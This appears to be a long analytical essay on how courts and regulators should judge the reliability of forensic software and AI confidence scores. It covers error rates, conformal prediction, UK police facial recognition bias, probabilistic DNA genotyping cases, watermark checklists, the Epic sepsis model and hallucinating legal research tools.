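| Leave them out | 1.5% (22 of 1,443) |
| Count them as acceptable answers | 1.0% (22 of 2,178) |
| Count them as errors | 34.8% (757 of 2,178) |

PCAST left "inconclusive" answers out of the error rate because prosecutors normally rely on an examiner's definite conclusions, so a juror needs to know how often those are wrong. Many practitioners regard "inconclusive" as the correct answer when the marks are too poor to support a conclusion, and some laboratories forbid examiners to exclude a match on fine marks alone. Critics, including the psychologists Itiel Dror and Nicholas Scurich in 2020, replied that an examiner who declines to answer when the evidence is sufficient has made a mistake. They also warned that examiners who know they are being tested can avoid errors by choosing "inconclusive" whenever they have doubts,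 and may be bolder in casework.

Poor marks on the cartridge cases can't fully explain the inconclusive answers. Examiners answered "inconclusive" in only 11 of 1,090 comparisons (1%) when the cases came from the same gun, compared with 34% when they came from different guns. An inconclusive answer was therefore evidence in the suspect's favour, although a jury would probably have treated it as neutral.

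AI systems that decline to answer some questions raise the same difficulty. Suppose the benefits software receives 1,000 questions, declines 300 and gets 35 of the other 700 wrong. The provider can advertise an error rate of 5% (35 of 700) or 3.5% (35 of 1,000), and a critic can say that the software failed on 33.5% of the questions (335 of 1,000). The caseworker who reads an answer needs the 5% figure. The head of the office also needs to know what happens to the 300 declined questions, which are probably the hard ones. If staff get 30 of them wrong, the office gets 65 of the 1,000 questions wrong, or 6.5%.

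The simplest solution is for the provider to publish the number of right, wrong and declined answers for each type of case, so that readers can calculate whichever rate they need. The provider should also fix the setting that controls when the system declines to answer before the test, and sell the product with the same setting. Otherwise it could test a cautious version that declines every difficult question and then sell one that answers nearly everything.

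### Conformal prediction

Software can also avoid the choice between answering and abstaining by listing several possible answers. Conformal prediction is a method for deciding how many to list so that the list contains the right answer at a chosen rate, such as 90%. The commonest version works as follows:

1. Collect n cases with known answers that the developer did not use to train the model. These are the calibration cases.
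2. For each case, subtract the probability that the model gave to the right answer from 1. The result is high when the right answer surprised the model.
3. Sort these n results from lowest to highest. For 90% coverage, take the one in position 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up, and call it q.
4. For a new case, list every answer to which the model gives a probability of at least 1 − q.

Suppose the office has 99 calibration cases. The position is 0.9 × (99 + 1), or 90th, and the 90th result is 0.85, so the software lists every answer with a probability of at least 15%. If it gives 70% to "last treated in 2023", 26% to "2024", 3% to "never" and 1% to "2022", the caseworker sees "2023 or 2024". She now knows that she needs to open the file and which years to look for.

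The guarantee comes from an argument about ranking. If the new case resembles the calibration cases, its result is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 positions among them. It has a 90% chance of falling in one of the first 90, and whenever it does, the list includes the right answer. The argument works even if the model's probabilities are badly calibrated, but a poor model produces longer lists.

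The 90% is an average over all new cases and all the sets of calibration cases that the office might have drawn. With only 99 calibration cases, the office's actual coverage will usually be between about 83% and 95%. More calibration cases narrow this range, but they do not help if the new cases differ from them.

As with calibration, a good average can hide poor results for one group. If coverage is 95% for 800 typed files and 70% for 200 handwritten ones, it is still 90% overall. Calibrating each group separately extends the guarantee to each group, but not to each individual. Rina Foygel Barber and colleagues proved that, without further assumptions, a method that guaranteed coverage for every individual would have to give answers too broad to be useful.

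The caseworker will probably act without checking only when the list has a single answer, and the guarantee does not apply to those cases separately. Suppose 600 of 1,000 lists have one answer, which is right 86% of the time, and the other 400 contain the right answer 96% of the time. Coverage is 90% overall (516 plus 384), but the error rate is 14% in the cases where she relies on the software. A provider that uses conformal prediction should therefore report accuracy for single-answer lists as well as overall coverage.

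Free text has no fixed list of possible answers, so researchers have adapted the method to delete the least certain claims from each text until the remaining claims are all correct in the chosen share of texts. The resulting summary might contain few false statements but omit the line about the 2024 treatment, and the guarantee does not cover omissions.

### How a threshold changed false matches by ethnic group

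British police search about 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database for faces from CCTV, phones and doorbells. They run around 25,000 of these searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), using software from Cognitec. The software gives each photograph a similarity score and can be set to return only photographs that score above a threshold. The score is not a probability, so 0.8 does not mean an 80% chance that the two faces belong to the same person.

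*Facial Recognition Technologies*, which the government published in December 2025, gives the National Physical Laboratory's results for this software. The laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute, photographed 401 volunteers and searched for them among about 180,000 images. The volunteer was in the database for 3,513 searches and absent from it for 3,914. A search counted as a false positive if the volunteer was absent and the software returned anyone with a score above the threshold.

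| Threshold | Person found, when in the database | False positives: all | White | Asian | Black | Black women |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

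At a threshold of 0.90, the software made no false matches for any group. At 0.80, it found another 7% of the people who were in the database, but nearly all the false matches came from searches for Asian and Black volunteers. False matches harm the people in the database whom the software wrongly returns as possible suspects, and they usually belong to the same group as the person in the search photograph.

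Results also differed by race at the strictest threshold, 0.90, where the software found 98% of Asian volunteers who were in the database, 91% of white volunteers and 87% of Black volunteers. Failing to identify someone may leave a crime unsolved but does not put an innocent person under suspicion.

Some of these figures are less precise than they look. The 0.04% for white volunteers has a standard error of 0.04%, as one would expect if a single volunteer accounted for all the false matches. Press reports that the software misidentifies Black women "almost 100 times" as often as white women rest on that 0.04%. The laboratory found the disparity statistically significant, but the ratio could easily be 30 or several hundred. The zeros at 0.90 are also imprecise, because the volunteers included only 60 Black women. If each counts as one test, the exact bound shows only that fewer than about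 5% of such women would have produced a false match.

Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024 and raised the threshold. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that the chiefs reversed the decision the following month, after forces complained of fewer leads. The share of searches that returned a potential match had fallen from 56% to 14%. Police acknowledged in documents that the higher threshold "significantly reduces the impact of bias", but also described a significant loss of operational effectiveness.

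The published figures don't include how many of the lost leads were correct, which one would need to know to judge that decision. In the laboratory, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 lost only about 7% of true matches. Real search images are often blurred or badly lit, which lowers the scores of true matches, so police may have lost a much larger share. Most of the lost leads could still have been false.

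The Home Office and police chiefs refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold forces now use. The Home Office does say that the operational setting finds the right person in over 99% of searches when that person is in the database. In the laboratory's table, only thresholds of about 0.80 or lower achieve this, which suggests that the false positive rates in the lower rows are the relevant ones. The deputy commissioner of the ICO, the data protection regulator, said in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that her office had learned of the bias only the previous week.

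Even the right row of the table would not give the error rate in police use, because the real database is about 100 times as large as the test database, and more photographs mean more chances of a false match. Computer Weekly reported an earlier laboratory test of software from another company, NEC, in which the false match rate at a fixed threshold rose from 1 in 60,000 with a list of 1,000 people to 1 in 6,000 with a list of 10,000. If false matches grew in the same way on the national database, the 0.2% rate at a threshold of 0.85 would become nearly 20%. This is only a rough estimate, since the test database had equal numbers from each ethnic group and sex, and the real one does not.

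The share of leads that are false also depends on the base rate. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner reports that 81 of 4,006 facial searches by Police Scotland, or 2%, produced a positive match. If software had wrongly returned somebody in 2.7% of the other 3,925 searches, which was the laboratory's overall rate at 0.80, officers would have had about 106 false leads alongside the 81 good ones.

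The Home Office has bought replacement software from Idemia. Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan* reports that, in tests, the software found 100% of true matches and returned no false ones, for every group, at thresholds between 3052 and 3981. Those thresholds are on Idemia's own scale, so a police rule that requires "a score of at least 0.8" would be meaningless for the new software.

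The laboratory deliberately left out the officers who review each match, though the Home Office relies on them to catch false ones. By November 2025, forces had not reported any wrongful arrests from these searches, but nobody knows how many people police questioned because of a false match. A year later the police inspectorate found that some investigators did not know the results were intelligence and not evidence, and that some acted without making enough further enquiries (Bot Mutiny, *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests*, 2026, summarising a Guardian report). The error rate at the point of arrest depends on how often these officers reject a false match, which no published test has measured.

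## Independent review and general acceptance

A provider can measure an error rate by itself if it has enough checked answers, but peer review, standards and general acceptance depend on other people's judgment of the work. It therefore matters who those people are and whether they gain from approving it. Courts have examined these three Daubert factors most closely for probabilistic genotyping, the use of software to interpret mixtures of several people's DNA. Its output, like an AI confidence score, is a number that the people relying on it can't check for themselves.

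### What a likelihood ratio means

At each place on the genome that laboratories examine, a person normally has two variants, one from each parent. A gun that three people have touched might show five variants at one place. If they left only a few cells, some of their variants will be missing and stray ones may appear. The software works out how well different combinations of contributors would explain the data, then reports a likelihood ratio (LR):

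> LR = P(DNA data, if the suspect contributed) / P(DNA data, if an unrelated person contributed instead)

A ratio above 1 supports the claim that the suspect contributed, and one below 1 counts against it. The probability that he contributed also depends on the other evidence:

> odds after the DNA evidence = odds before it × LR

With a ratio of 1,000, the answer could be almost anything:

| Possible contributors, all equally likely before the test | Odds before | Probability after |
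| --- | --- | --- |
| The suspect and 1 other person | 1 to 1 | 99.9% |
| The suspect and 1,000 others | 1 to 1,000 | 50% |
| The suspect and 100,000 others | 1 to 100,000 | 1% |

The prosecutor's fallacy is reading a ratio of 1,000 as odds of 1,000 to 1 that the suspect contributed. This reading is correct only in the first row. Judges can make the same mistake. The New Jersey Appellate Division's *State v. Pickett* (2021) describes the ratio as comparing the probability that one person contributed with the probability that somebody else did. Nobody could calculate that comparison without the other evidence.

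When the ratio is very large, the starting odds hardly matter. With a ratio of 11.5 trillion, the odds that the suspect was a contributor would still be about 1,400 to 1 if all 8 billion people on Earth had been equally likely contributors. But the formula leaves out some explanations, such as contaminated or mixed-up samples. If there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that such an error put the suspect's DNA in the data, the data have at least that chance of arising without him, so the ratio for the evidence as a whole can't be much above 10,000, whatever the software reports.

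The ratio also does not show how the DNA got there. Sutton (2021), a federal judge in *United States v. Gissantaner* (not the Ohio judge of the same name in *Carr*), pointed out that the 49 million to 1 ratio in that case was based on eight or nine cells. Police had found the gun in a chest belonging to Gissantaner's roommate, and a handshake could have transferred the cells.

The New Jersey judges thought likelihood ratios unusually hard to test. A tester can compare a breathalyser reading with a blood sample, but a single likelihood ratio, like a single "92% confident", has no true value to compare it with. Testers can still check ratios in groups. If the ratios are accurate, those of about 1,000 will occur 1,000 times as often among people who contributed to a test mixture as among people who did not, so at most about 1 in 1,000 non-contributors should get a ratio of 1,000 or more. Among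 27,000 non-contributors, that means at most about 27 people, and a count of 200 would reveal a fault. Testers also need to check contributors, because a program could pass this test and still give them ratios that are too low. Even with both groups, a test of this size provides very little evidence about ratios in the trillions.

### What the Third Circuit accepted in *Anderson*

The fullest recent treatment is Bove's (2026) opinion for a federal appeals court in *United States v. Anderson*. Pennsylvania police had found a gun in a bag with Hunter Anderson's ID. The state laboratory could not say whether the DNA mixture on the gun included his, so police sent the data to Cybergenetics, a Pittsburgh company, whose program TrueAllele produced the ratio of 11.5 trillion. After a two-day hearing, the trial judge ruled the evidence admissible. Anderson pleaded guilty but kept his right to appeal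 that ruling. The appeals court upheld it, finding the program "reliable enough".

He treated the first Daubert factor mainly as a question of whether the program could be tested, which laboratories can do by mixing DNA from known people. The defence had also received the algorithm, a computer running TrueAllele and about 27,000 DNA profiles to test on that computer. This was far more than Cybercheck's opponents ever got. Cybergenetics had run the data through five programs from other developers, and all gave similar ratios. That is good evidence against a serious error specific to TrueAllele, but it can't rule out a contaminated sample, because all six programs used the same laboratory data.

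Mark Perlin, the company's founder, based the error rate partly on a 2014 study he had carried out with Virginia's forensic laboratory. The study found a false positive rate of 0.005%, or 1 in 20,000, where a false positive is a ratio that points to someone who did not contribute. He put the rate for human analysts at 2% to 6%. False positives became rarer as the ratio rose, and he estimated an error rate of 1 in 146 trillion for a ratio as high as Anderson's.

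The first figure is a measurement, but it comes from a study of 72 criminal cases and is weak evidence about mixtures unlike those. The second can only be a calculation from a model. By the rule given earlier, demonstrating it would take more than 400 trillion comparisons without an error. Ordinary laboratory mistakes must be far more common than 1 in 146 trillion, so a juror who took that figure as the chance of any error would be badly misled.

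Anderson's lawyers argued that the company's rates ignored mistakes in the code. Their expert gave an industry average of six errors per thousand lines, which would mean about 1,000 errors in TrueAllele's roughly 170,000 lines. But an average for all software doesn't show that any of these errors would change a ratio, and Bove dismissed the argument as speculation.

On standards, Bove cited validation guidelines that an FBI-sponsored working group published in 2015 and a national standard from 2020. The evidence that TrueAllele met the 2020 standard was a summary written by Cybergenetics. Anderson disputed parts of the summary, and Bove left that dispute for cross-examination, along with the complaint about peer review. The government had presented 42 validation studies. Eight were peer-reviewed, and Perlin helped write seven of those. Bove thought the important point was that the reviewers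 were anonymous and independent.

The case for general acceptance rested largely on how widely TrueAllele had been used. Perlin testified that about 400 organisations had used it over more than 25 years, that over 250 criminal defence teams had used it, and that it had been found admissible in 37 cases. The defence experts replied that computer scientists did not accept it. Bove held that computer science was the wrong field because the method belonged to forensic DNA identification.

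He also refused to order disclosure of the source code, and his main grounds were reasonable. The defence had the algorithm and a log of changes and bug fixes, and could run its own tests. One of its experts had already seen the code under a court order in another case, though with less access than he wanted, and had linked no specific fault to the result. Bove also suggested that the defence could have compared the change log with the published code of other programs. This argument is weaker, because another program's code can't reveal a typing mistake in TrueAllele's.

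### How much weight developers' studies deserve

Sutton had taken the same view of peer review in *Gissantaner*, which concerned STRmix, a rival program. The trial judge had wanted studies by people independent of STRmix's developers, but Sutton ruled that the peer-review factor does not require them. He noted that the main developer was a New Zealand civil servant, and added that a profit motive would not have changed the result, since private companies had developed many medical breakthroughs, including COVID-19 vaccines.

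The vaccine comparison supports a stricter rule than the one he applied. Companies ran their own vaccine trials, but regulators approved the plans, examined the data on individual patients and could inspect the trial sites. A journal's reviewers usually see only a manuscript. They can object to a weak method, but they can rarely find out whether the authors left out unfavourable cases or ran a different version of the software. They never see studies that a developer chooses not to submit.

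The judges in *Pickett* gave developers' studies much less weight. They counted 36 validation studies of TrueAllele, seven of them peer reviewed. Perlin was an author of six of these and had given professional guidance on the seventh. The judges quoted PCAST, which thought it "completely appropriate" for developers to evaluate their own methods but also wanted evaluations from groups that had not developed them. They added that police laboratories, which had taken part in some studies, have their own interest in keeping a program they use. Anderson's corresponding figures of 42, eight and seven show little change.

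Laboratories that use a program have the advantage of being able to test it on their own samples. Duke Law's *Amicus Brief in Gissander* (2020) recounts that the trial judge in *Gissantaner* focused on whether the Michigan police laboratory had validated STRmix on samples as complex as the one in that case, in which the third contributor had supplied only 7% of the DNA, about 49 picograms. Sutton found that the laboratory had tested mixtures in which one person supplied as little as 4%, or 26 picograms. The laboratory's summary left out the mixtures most similar to the case sample, and its supplementary data did not give their false positive rates. Sutton considered these omissions a matter for the jury, but a regulator approving software for thousands of decisions should ask for the missing rates.

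Control over the test may matter more than authorship of the report. A developer has most influence over a result when it selects the test cases, knows the answers in advance, or decides which results to publish. If the benefits office selects 500 files, two caseworkers mark them before the provider sees anything, and everyone agrees beforehand to publish the result, the provider can help write the report without doing much damage. An independent professor who tests 500 files supplied by the provider offers less protection against the provider's influence. Outsiders also need permission to test, and draft Rule 707 mentions licences for research.

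### What inspecting the code has found

The case for reading source code rests mostly on the Forensic Statistical Tool (FST), a genotyping program that New York City's medical examiner developed and used in thousands of prosecutions. FST had been through validation studies, but after a federal judge ordered the office to disclose the code, a defence expert, Nathaniel Adams, found a function that none of the publications or validation materials described. The function dropped a location on the genome from the calculation, without notifying the user, if the population frequencies of the variants there added up to more than 0.97.

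At some DNA locations, almost anyone's DNA would fit the mixture. If a suspect's DNA does not fit there, that is evidence in the suspect's favour, and dropping the location from the calculation could discard it. The New Jersey Appellate Division concluded that FST had overestimated the likelihood of guilt. After the disclosure, the medical examiner's office announced that it would phase out the program.

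Programmers may have added the function after a validation study. If so, the study tested a version that was no longer in use, and repeating it on the new version might have caught the change. The version of TrueAllele in Pickett's case was also newer than every validation study that prosecutors cited, according to Upturn, a technology and justice group that filed a brief.

Repeating the tests would not always be enough, because a fault can depend on an unusual input. If it affects 1 mixture in 1,000, a study of 300 mixtures has a 74% chance (0.999^300) of missing it, while a laboratory that handles 10,000 mixtures will encounter it about ten times. Someone reading the code could notice the condition at once and write a test that triggers it. Reading the code cannot replace testing either, because a reader might find nothing wrong with a program that faithfully carries out a mistaken theory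 of how DNA degrades, whereas tests on real mixtures could show that its ratios were too high.

The errors found in STRmix are weaker evidence for code inspection than the software's critics suggest. The judges in *Pickett* first wrote that analysts had found misleading errors after a court forced the developers to reveal the code, but later acknowledged the state's reply that testing had found the errors first. In a brief, the computer scientists Mats Heimdahl and Jeanna Matthews counted at least 13 coding faults, one of which affected 60 criminal cases and required new likelihood ratios in 24. The developers replied in a statement, STRmix (2021), that some of the outside briefs' claims about their software were incorrect.

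Corey Pickett was accused of a shooting in Jersey City that killed one person and wounded a ten-year-old girl. TrueAllele had linked him to a revolver and a ski mask, and his lawyers wanted to examine its code before they cross-examined Perlin. Cybergenetics offered to let a defense expert inspect the code under supervision, but the expert could take only handwritten notes and would automatically owe $1 million for any breach. The code ran to 170,000 lines, which Perlin thought would take one person eight and a half years to read. AI tools can now search that much code far faster. The appeal judges ordered full access under a court order protecting the company's secrets, and noted that a standard order for patent disputes in Northern California includes no automatic fine. They did not find TrueAllele unreliable. Their rule covers novel genotyping software and requires a defendant to first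 show a specific need for the code.

Access is useful only if someone then carries out a review. In *State v. Caneiro*, another New Jersey murder case, Judge Lemieux (2025) heard twelve days of testimony and argument about STRmix. Computer scientists for the defence told him that a comprehensive review was essential, but none had completed one for the hearing. He admitted the STRmix evidence.

Reviewers can learn less from the code when a confidence score comes from a large language model. The model's behaviour depends mainly on billions of numbers acquired in training, and reading the code won't show whether answers scored at 92% are right 92% of the time. Reviewers have to test that on cases with known answers. But the model is surrounded by ordinary code, which can contain an FST-style fault. Suppose the benefits software silently skips pages it can't read, then calculates its confidence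 from the rest. The caseworker would see a high score for files with missing evidence, and tests on fully readable files would never reveal the problem. A reviewer with access to the code that prepares files and adjusts scores could find such a rule in an afternoon.

A regulator could require tests of every version in use and give an independent reviewer confidential access to the surrounding code. That would be cheaper than disclosing everything to every claimant and would not depend on a claimant being able to afford an expert.

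### Whose acceptance counts

Bove worried that if computer scientists had a say in general acceptance, there would be no limit to where they were consulted, since nearly all science uses software. The New Jersey judges had already noted that TrueAllele combines several disciplines and that geneticists can't vouch for its programming. Both concerns are easier to address by first asking which part of the claim each group is qualified to judge.

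Several kinds of expert are needed to assess a claim such as "between 89% and 95% of summary lines marked 90–94% confident have support in the file". Caseworkers and doctors can judge what counts as support. Statisticians can judge whether the sample and the calculation justify the range, and software engineers can check whether the product on sale is the one that was tested. Vendors know most about how the score works, but their agreement that a score is good is weak evidence because they all sell one. If clinicians like a score but no statistician has seen a calibration table, the most important part of the claim lacks expert support.

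Wide use is an even poorer substitute for scientific agreement. In *Gissantaner*, Sutton wrote that more than 45 of about 200 US forensic laboratories used STRmix, and quoted a description of it as the "market leader". A laboratory may choose a program because it is cheap, because the FBI uses it, or because courts already admit it. Use is better evidence when the users regularly check results and would notice errors. TrueAllele's use by 250 defence teams is some evidence that it doesn't simply favour prosecutors, although defence lawyers normally present a result only if it helps their client.

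FST shows how poorly use and acceptance can reflect quality. Sutton cited a 2020 Second Circuit decision that treated FST as generally accepted although only one laboratory had used it. That year, New York's highest court held in *People v. Williams* that lower courts had been wrong to rely on repeated rulings and should have looked for support from people "with no professional interest in its acceptance".

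Court rulings can multiply in the same way. The first appellate ruling to admit TrueAllele, in Pennsylvania in 2012, relied on two studies, both by Perlin, and did not mention his role. Later courts cited that ruling without examining the question further, which the New Jersey Appellate Division called a "house of cards". The 37 cases counted in *Anderson* may therefore represent far fewer than 37 separate examinations. Courts can also reconsider methods they have accepted for a very long time. Pease, Strauss and Goff, in *NJ Fingerprint Ruling Shows Forensic Reliability Isn't Static*, describe an April 2025 decision in which New Jersey appeal judges required a reliability hearing for fingerprint evidence, although courts had accepted such evidence for more than a century. The state's Supreme Court then reviewed the case.

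Acceptance of a method also differs from acceptance of a product that uses it. In September 2025 a New York judge, Timothy Mazzei, admitted DNA results from rootless hairs against Rex Heuermann, who was charged with killing seven women. Law360's *Judge Accepts DNA Evidence In Gilgo Beach Case* (2025) reports that whole genome sequencing had never passed such a strict admissibility test. IBDGem, the software that interpreted the results, was relatively new, but according to Newsday the ruling relied on scientists' acceptance of the principles behind it. Sound principles are necessary but not sufficient. FST also used an accepted general approach, and its fault was in how one office had programmed it.

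AI providers can easily blur this distinction. A provider might advertise that its score uses semantic entropy, a method published in *Nature*. That could be true even if the product groups answers badly, generates only three of them, or converts the result into an untested percentage. An established method can even rank answers in the wrong direction, as the test of six methods on small models showed.

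### Technical standards and reporting guidelines

The best-known AI standards mostly concern something other than whether a confidence score is right. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023 by the two main international standards organisations, covers how an organisation manages its AI, including its policies, responsibilities and risk assessments. A certificate shows that an auditor has examined those arrangements, not that answers marked 90% are right 90% of the time. ISO/IEC TS 4213 (2022) is more technical and covers how to measure and compare the performance of classification systems. Neither document sets a minimum level of calibration for consequential decisions.

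The standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been writing standards to support the EU's AI Act. A provider that follows an officially recognised standard is legally presumed to meet the requirements that standard covers. The European Commission asked the two bodies to cover accuracy and how providers should declare it. If the resulting standards cover only the accuracy of outputs, a provider could comply while attaching useless confidence scores to them. A short requirement to publish a calibration table wherever a product displays a confidence score as a percentage would close that gap.

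Medical researchers have made the most progress on calibration. TRIPOD+AI, which Gary Collins and colleagues published in the *BMJ* in 2024, is a 27-item guideline for reporting studies of models that predict a diagnosis or outcome. Authors should state how they measured performance (for example, calibration, discrimination and clinical usefulness), give confidence intervals, include results for important patient groups, and describe any recalibration. A companion guideline, TRIPOD-LLM, covers studies of language models. A hospital could use these lists to ask a vendor for missing information. But the guidelines only cover reporting, so a study of a very poorly calibrated model can still comply if it fully discloses the poor calibration.

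### A readiness checklist that passed a failing detector

A regulator might want to score all these considerations with points, as Tamim and Khan (2026) did for watermarks in *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness*. Watermarks are statistical patterns that a language model leaves in its text so that a detector can recognise it later. Their checklist for watermarking methods has 12 criteria worth up to five points each, based on the Daubert factors and a US guide to digital forensics. A method needs at least 40 of the 60 points and must also pass three compulsory tests, called gates. Tamim and Khan then measured how three watermarking methods performed.

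| Method | Checklist points | Watermarked texts missed | Human-written texts wrongly flagged, after paraphrasing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unigram | 40 | 25 of 30 (83%) | 0 of 237 |
| KGW | 37 | 21 of 30 (70%) | 0 of 237 |
| SynthID-Text, open-source version | 35 | 24 of 30 (80%) | 10 of 184 (5.4%) |

Unigram was the only method to pass, with a rating of "conditionally forensic ready", but it also missed the most texts. The model that had written the texts then paraphrased the ones the detector had caught, and the detector missed all 41 paraphrases.

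The checklist's structure explains how this could happen. The first gate requires documented error rates that others can calculate, but sets no limit on them, so a method with a known miss rate of 83% can pass. The third gate requires repeatable results, and a program run twice with the same settings will usually repeat its mistakes. Points for peer review, documentation, efficiency and accessibility can make up for poor detection. A method could score zero for both robustness and detectability and still get 50 points from the other ten criteria.

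The experiment was small, and its 50-token texts made detection difficult because a watermark is easier to detect in a longer text. Unigram's detector counts tokens from a favoured list and requires a count four standard deviations above chance. If half of all tokens are on the list, a 50-token text must contain at least 40 of them (80%), while a 200-token text must contain only 129 (65%). Tamim and Khan acknowledge that the study needs more and longer texts.

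They also go too far in calling Unigram useless as evidence. It detected 17% of watermarked texts and flagged none of the 237 human ones, and the top of their range for the false positive rate is 1.6%. A positive result is therefore at least about ten times as likely for a watermarked text as for a human one (a likelihood ratio of 10 or more), though this figure is rough because it rests on 30 watermarked texts. A negative result has a likelihood ratio of about 0.83, so it is almost no use to a court. A judge would mainly need to know this difference, and a single verdict of "ready" or "not ready" leaves it out.

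Tamim and Khan conclude that a points score cannot fully measure whether a method works, and recommend adversarial tests alongside the scorecard. A regulator could go further and not let points for documentation offset a failure in use. For the benefits software, it could set a maximum error rate among the answers that staff accept without reading, and require the provider to meet it before anyone considers the documentation.

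## Checking the score in the setting where it will be used

A limit on errors among accepted answers protects claimants only if someone measures those errors in the office's own files. Courts similarly require experts to apply a sound method reliably to the case at hand under Rule 702. The nearest equivalent for software is external validation, in which someone, preferably not the developer, tests the system on people, places or periods other than those used to build it.

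A score can pass the provider's tests and still fail in the benefits office. The office's claimants may have rarer illnesses than the people in the test, or their hospitals may send poor scans of paper notes. If the software makes more mistakes on these files, more of its unflagged answers will be wrong, as the earlier base-rate arithmetic showed. The provider may also replace the language model behind the product. Staff also change what they enter, for example by typing shorter questions once they are used to the software. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) cites evidence that the calibration of models built to return probabilities shifts with the wording of a question, so these changes can affect the score.

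### A sepsis alert in Michigan

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, which supplies electronic patient records, released a model in 2018 that scores each hospital patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), University of Michigan researchers tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients. Sepsis occurred in 7% of the stays. The model's AUROC was only 0.63.

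Epic's own documents gave 0.76 to 0.83, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. Michigan had chosen an alert threshold within Epic's suggested range. At that threshold, the model raised alerts for 18% of patients but missed 67% of those with sepsis, and only 12% of the alerts were correct. Only 7% of the patients with sepsis were flagged by the model but missed by clinicians.

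Epic replied that the analysis didn't account for the tuning a hospital should do before using the model. It also said that the threshold was relatively low, which suits a rapid response team that wants to assess many patients, and that a higher one would produce fewer false alarms. The point about the threshold is weak, because raising it would have caused the model to miss even more than the 67% of sepsis cases it already missed. Nor could a higher threshold have changed the AUROC, which doesn't depend on any one threshold. The point about tuning is better, because in making it Epic concedes that the figures in its documents would not automatically apply to a new hospital.

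Part of the gap arose because the two sides defined sepsis differently. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considered imprecise and not clinically meaningful. The model also used antibiotic orders to predict sepsis. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so the score could rise after the doctor had noticed it.

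*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that this first version's AUROC ranged from 0.47 to 0.83 in external validations. A study of nine hospitals, summarised in the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, found that the model performed worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common. Epic's figures may well have been accurate for the hospitals that produced them.

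Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which hospitals can tune on their own past patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested this version at four health systems that had tuned it. To compare the systems, they found the score at which the model caught 60% of sepsis cases in each.

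| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hospital encounters | 32,642 | 36,211 | 54,420 | 103,818 |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score that catches 60% of sepsis cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The new version did better than the old one at every site, and its results were close to the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported. But a score of 20 would have triggered an alert only in Michigan. Another hospital using the same product could miss many of the cases it expected to catch if it copied Emory's threshold of 37.

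The 60% figure also excludes patients who developed sepsis in the first hour and had no blood count available, because Epic advises against relying on scores from that hour without one. In Michigan, these patients made up 30% of sepsis cases, so an alert that caught 60% of the rest would have caught about 42% of all cases.

### Legal research tools advertised as free of hallucinations

Companies that sell legal research tools have made stronger promises than Epic did. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, said it avoided hallucinations by relying on trusted content. Their tools use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a database for relevant documents and then gives them to a language model, which writes the answer.

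Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, wrote 202 legal questions and registered them publicly before running the test, so they could not pick questions that the tools had already failed. The questions covered general research, differences between courts and periods, simple facts about cases, and false assumptions that a good answer would correct. Three lawyers graded the answers by hand. A fourth person, who had not seen their grades, regraded 48 answers and agreed on 85% of them.

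The researchers counted an answer as hallucinated if it was wrong or cited a source that did not support it. An answer was incomplete if the tool declined to respond or gave no supporting source.

| Product | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | 20% | 62% | 17% |

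Lexis+ AI's advertised promise was true only in a narrow sense. When Magesh and colleagues asked it about notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, whom they had invented, it supplied an opinion with a citation. They point out that a link to a real document is little help if the document does not support the answer. Such errors may be more dangerous than an invented case, because a lawyer has to read the source to find them.

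The first version of the study tested Thomson Reuters' Ask Practical Law AI instead of Westlaw's main AI tool. Thomson Reuters objected that Ask Practical Law AI was not intended for researching cases and statutes, according to LawNext's *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024). This was a fair criticism, but the company had refused the researchers access to the Westlaw tool three times. It then granted access, and the Westlaw tool hallucinated about twice as often as Ask Practical Law AI. LexisNexis said that the researchers had not contacted it beforehand and that its own research showed a lower hallucination rate, according to Lerner in Law360.

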